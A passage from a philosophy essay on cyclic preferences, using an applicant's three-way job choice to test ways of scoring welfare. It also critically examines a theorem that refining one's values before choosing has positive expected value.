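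| Teaching | Teaching over clinic (200) | Research over teaching (300) | −100 |
| Clinic | Clinic over research (100) | Teaching over clinic (200) | −100 |

Research comes out best, and Mara keeps all three of her preferences. The scores are the same net totals that produced the least-squares ranking, but the adviser now takes them to show only that the research post would satisfy her preferences most, on balance, not that she secretly ranks research first.

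This compromise runs into trouble if the teaching post disappears. Mara then has to choose between research and the clinic, and she prefers the clinic. If the theory counts all three preferences, research keeps its score of 200 and the clinic its score of −100, so the theory recommends the post she likes less. If it counts only her preference between the two remaining posts, the clinic scores 100 and research −100, so the clinic is better. But then whether the clinic is better for her than research depends on whether she could also have taught.

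An adviser who weighs Mara's preferences also ignores that they, unlike the engineer's desires, are all-things-considered. She could complain that the adviser has treated her three final verdicts as considerations.

He could avoid this complaint by adding up the desires behind her preferences, such as the desire to help patients or to do interesting work. But any method that gives each post a single score will produce a ranking that conflicts with at least one of her preferences, because numbers cannot form a cycle. Such a theory leaves her attitudes alone but still imposes transitivity on what is good for her. The same is true of Lin's proposal if we use it to score how much she would favour each post once she had it. Those scores might be a good guide to how well her life would go in each job, but they would not show how she values the jobs now.

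To leave everything uncorrected, the adviser would have to report only how the person compares each pair of posts. This seems the most accurate description of someone who knowingly keeps her cycle, but the adviser could not then say what she should choose, except that she should avoid the factory. That is probably a problem for an adviser whose client has to accept an offer by Friday, though subjectivists who care mainly about measuring welfare may not mind.

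### Whether refining one's values preserves them

Mara could refuse to remove her cycle and still think harder about what she wants. London and Mohseni prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) that this kind of reflection before acting has positive expected value under certain conditions. In their main example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and at first they see only a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some reflection, the arborist realises that she wants the seeds, and the baker realises that he wants the rind. Giving her the seeds and him the rind suits both of them better than splitting the orange down the middle.

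They call this *value refinement*. A person begins with a coarsely described option, *A*, and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out, which she comes to value at *u*₁ and *u*₂. Let *q* be the probability that she would carry out *A* in the first way. The theorem has four main assumptions:

1. Her initial preferences satisfy the axioms of a standard decision theory, including transitivity and completeness, so that a utility function *U*₀ represents them.
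2. She expects refinement to leave the average value of the option unchanged: *U*₀(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂], where E means the expected value.
3. She thinks there is some chance that *u*₁ and *u*₂ will differ.
4. Refinement costs nothing.

The proof relies on the fact that the larger of two different numbers is always greater than a weighted average of them, provided both have some weight. If *A* is her best option at the start, then

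E[max(*u*₁, *u*₂)] > E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂] = *U*₀(*A*).

Suppose an applicant with coherent preferences values a research post at 8, more than any other job she could have. She has not considered whether to work on theory or experiments, and thinks she is equally likely to end up doing either. She expects that on reflection she will value one at 10 and the other at 6, but does not know which. The post's expected value is 8 if she accepts it without reflecting, but reflecting first lets her choose the work she values at 10. London and Mohseni consider the case where each step of refining her preferences takes away a fixed amount of value and the benefits steadily diminish. They show that she should continue as long as the next step's expected gain is at least the amount it takes away.

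They conclude that rational choice has two stages, refining one's values and then maximising. They distinguish refinement from a change in preferences, and describe refinement as "more precise specification of commitments that an agent already endorses". The theorem depends on this description but does not establish it. Suppose the applicant would be equally happy with theory and experiments, and values each at 8. A pill would make her value one at 10 and the other at 6, with equal chances of either being the favourite. The average remains 8 and the two values differ, so the same calculation gives the pill an expected benefit of 2. But the pill has not helped her discover anything. She gains nothing by the values she had before taking it, and the extra 2 appears only when we use the values it gave her.

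The assumption about averages excludes changes of value that a person can predict on average. Suppose an altruist knows that a certain novel turns most of its readers into egoists. She expects to value her charity work less after reading it, so the theorem does not imply that she should read it. But the assumption allows changes that are as likely to raise the value of an option as to lower it, so to apply the theorem to what a person already values, we must also assume that refinement preserves her values.

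No utility function represents cyclic preferences, so Mara does not meet the theorem's first assumption, and the theorem gives her no reason to remove her cycle. Refinement might still help her. London and Mohseni show in a related result that someone who cannot decide how to weigh two values may discover a version of one of her options that is better than the alternatives by both values, and she can then choose it without weighing them. The engineer, for example, might find that she could take the post abroad and spend every summer with her parents.

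Mara might similarly ask whether the clinic would let her spend two days a week on research. If she preferred that arrangement to all three original posts, she would have a best option. Her preferences among the original posts would still form a cycle, but she could accept the new arrangement without giving up any of those preferences.
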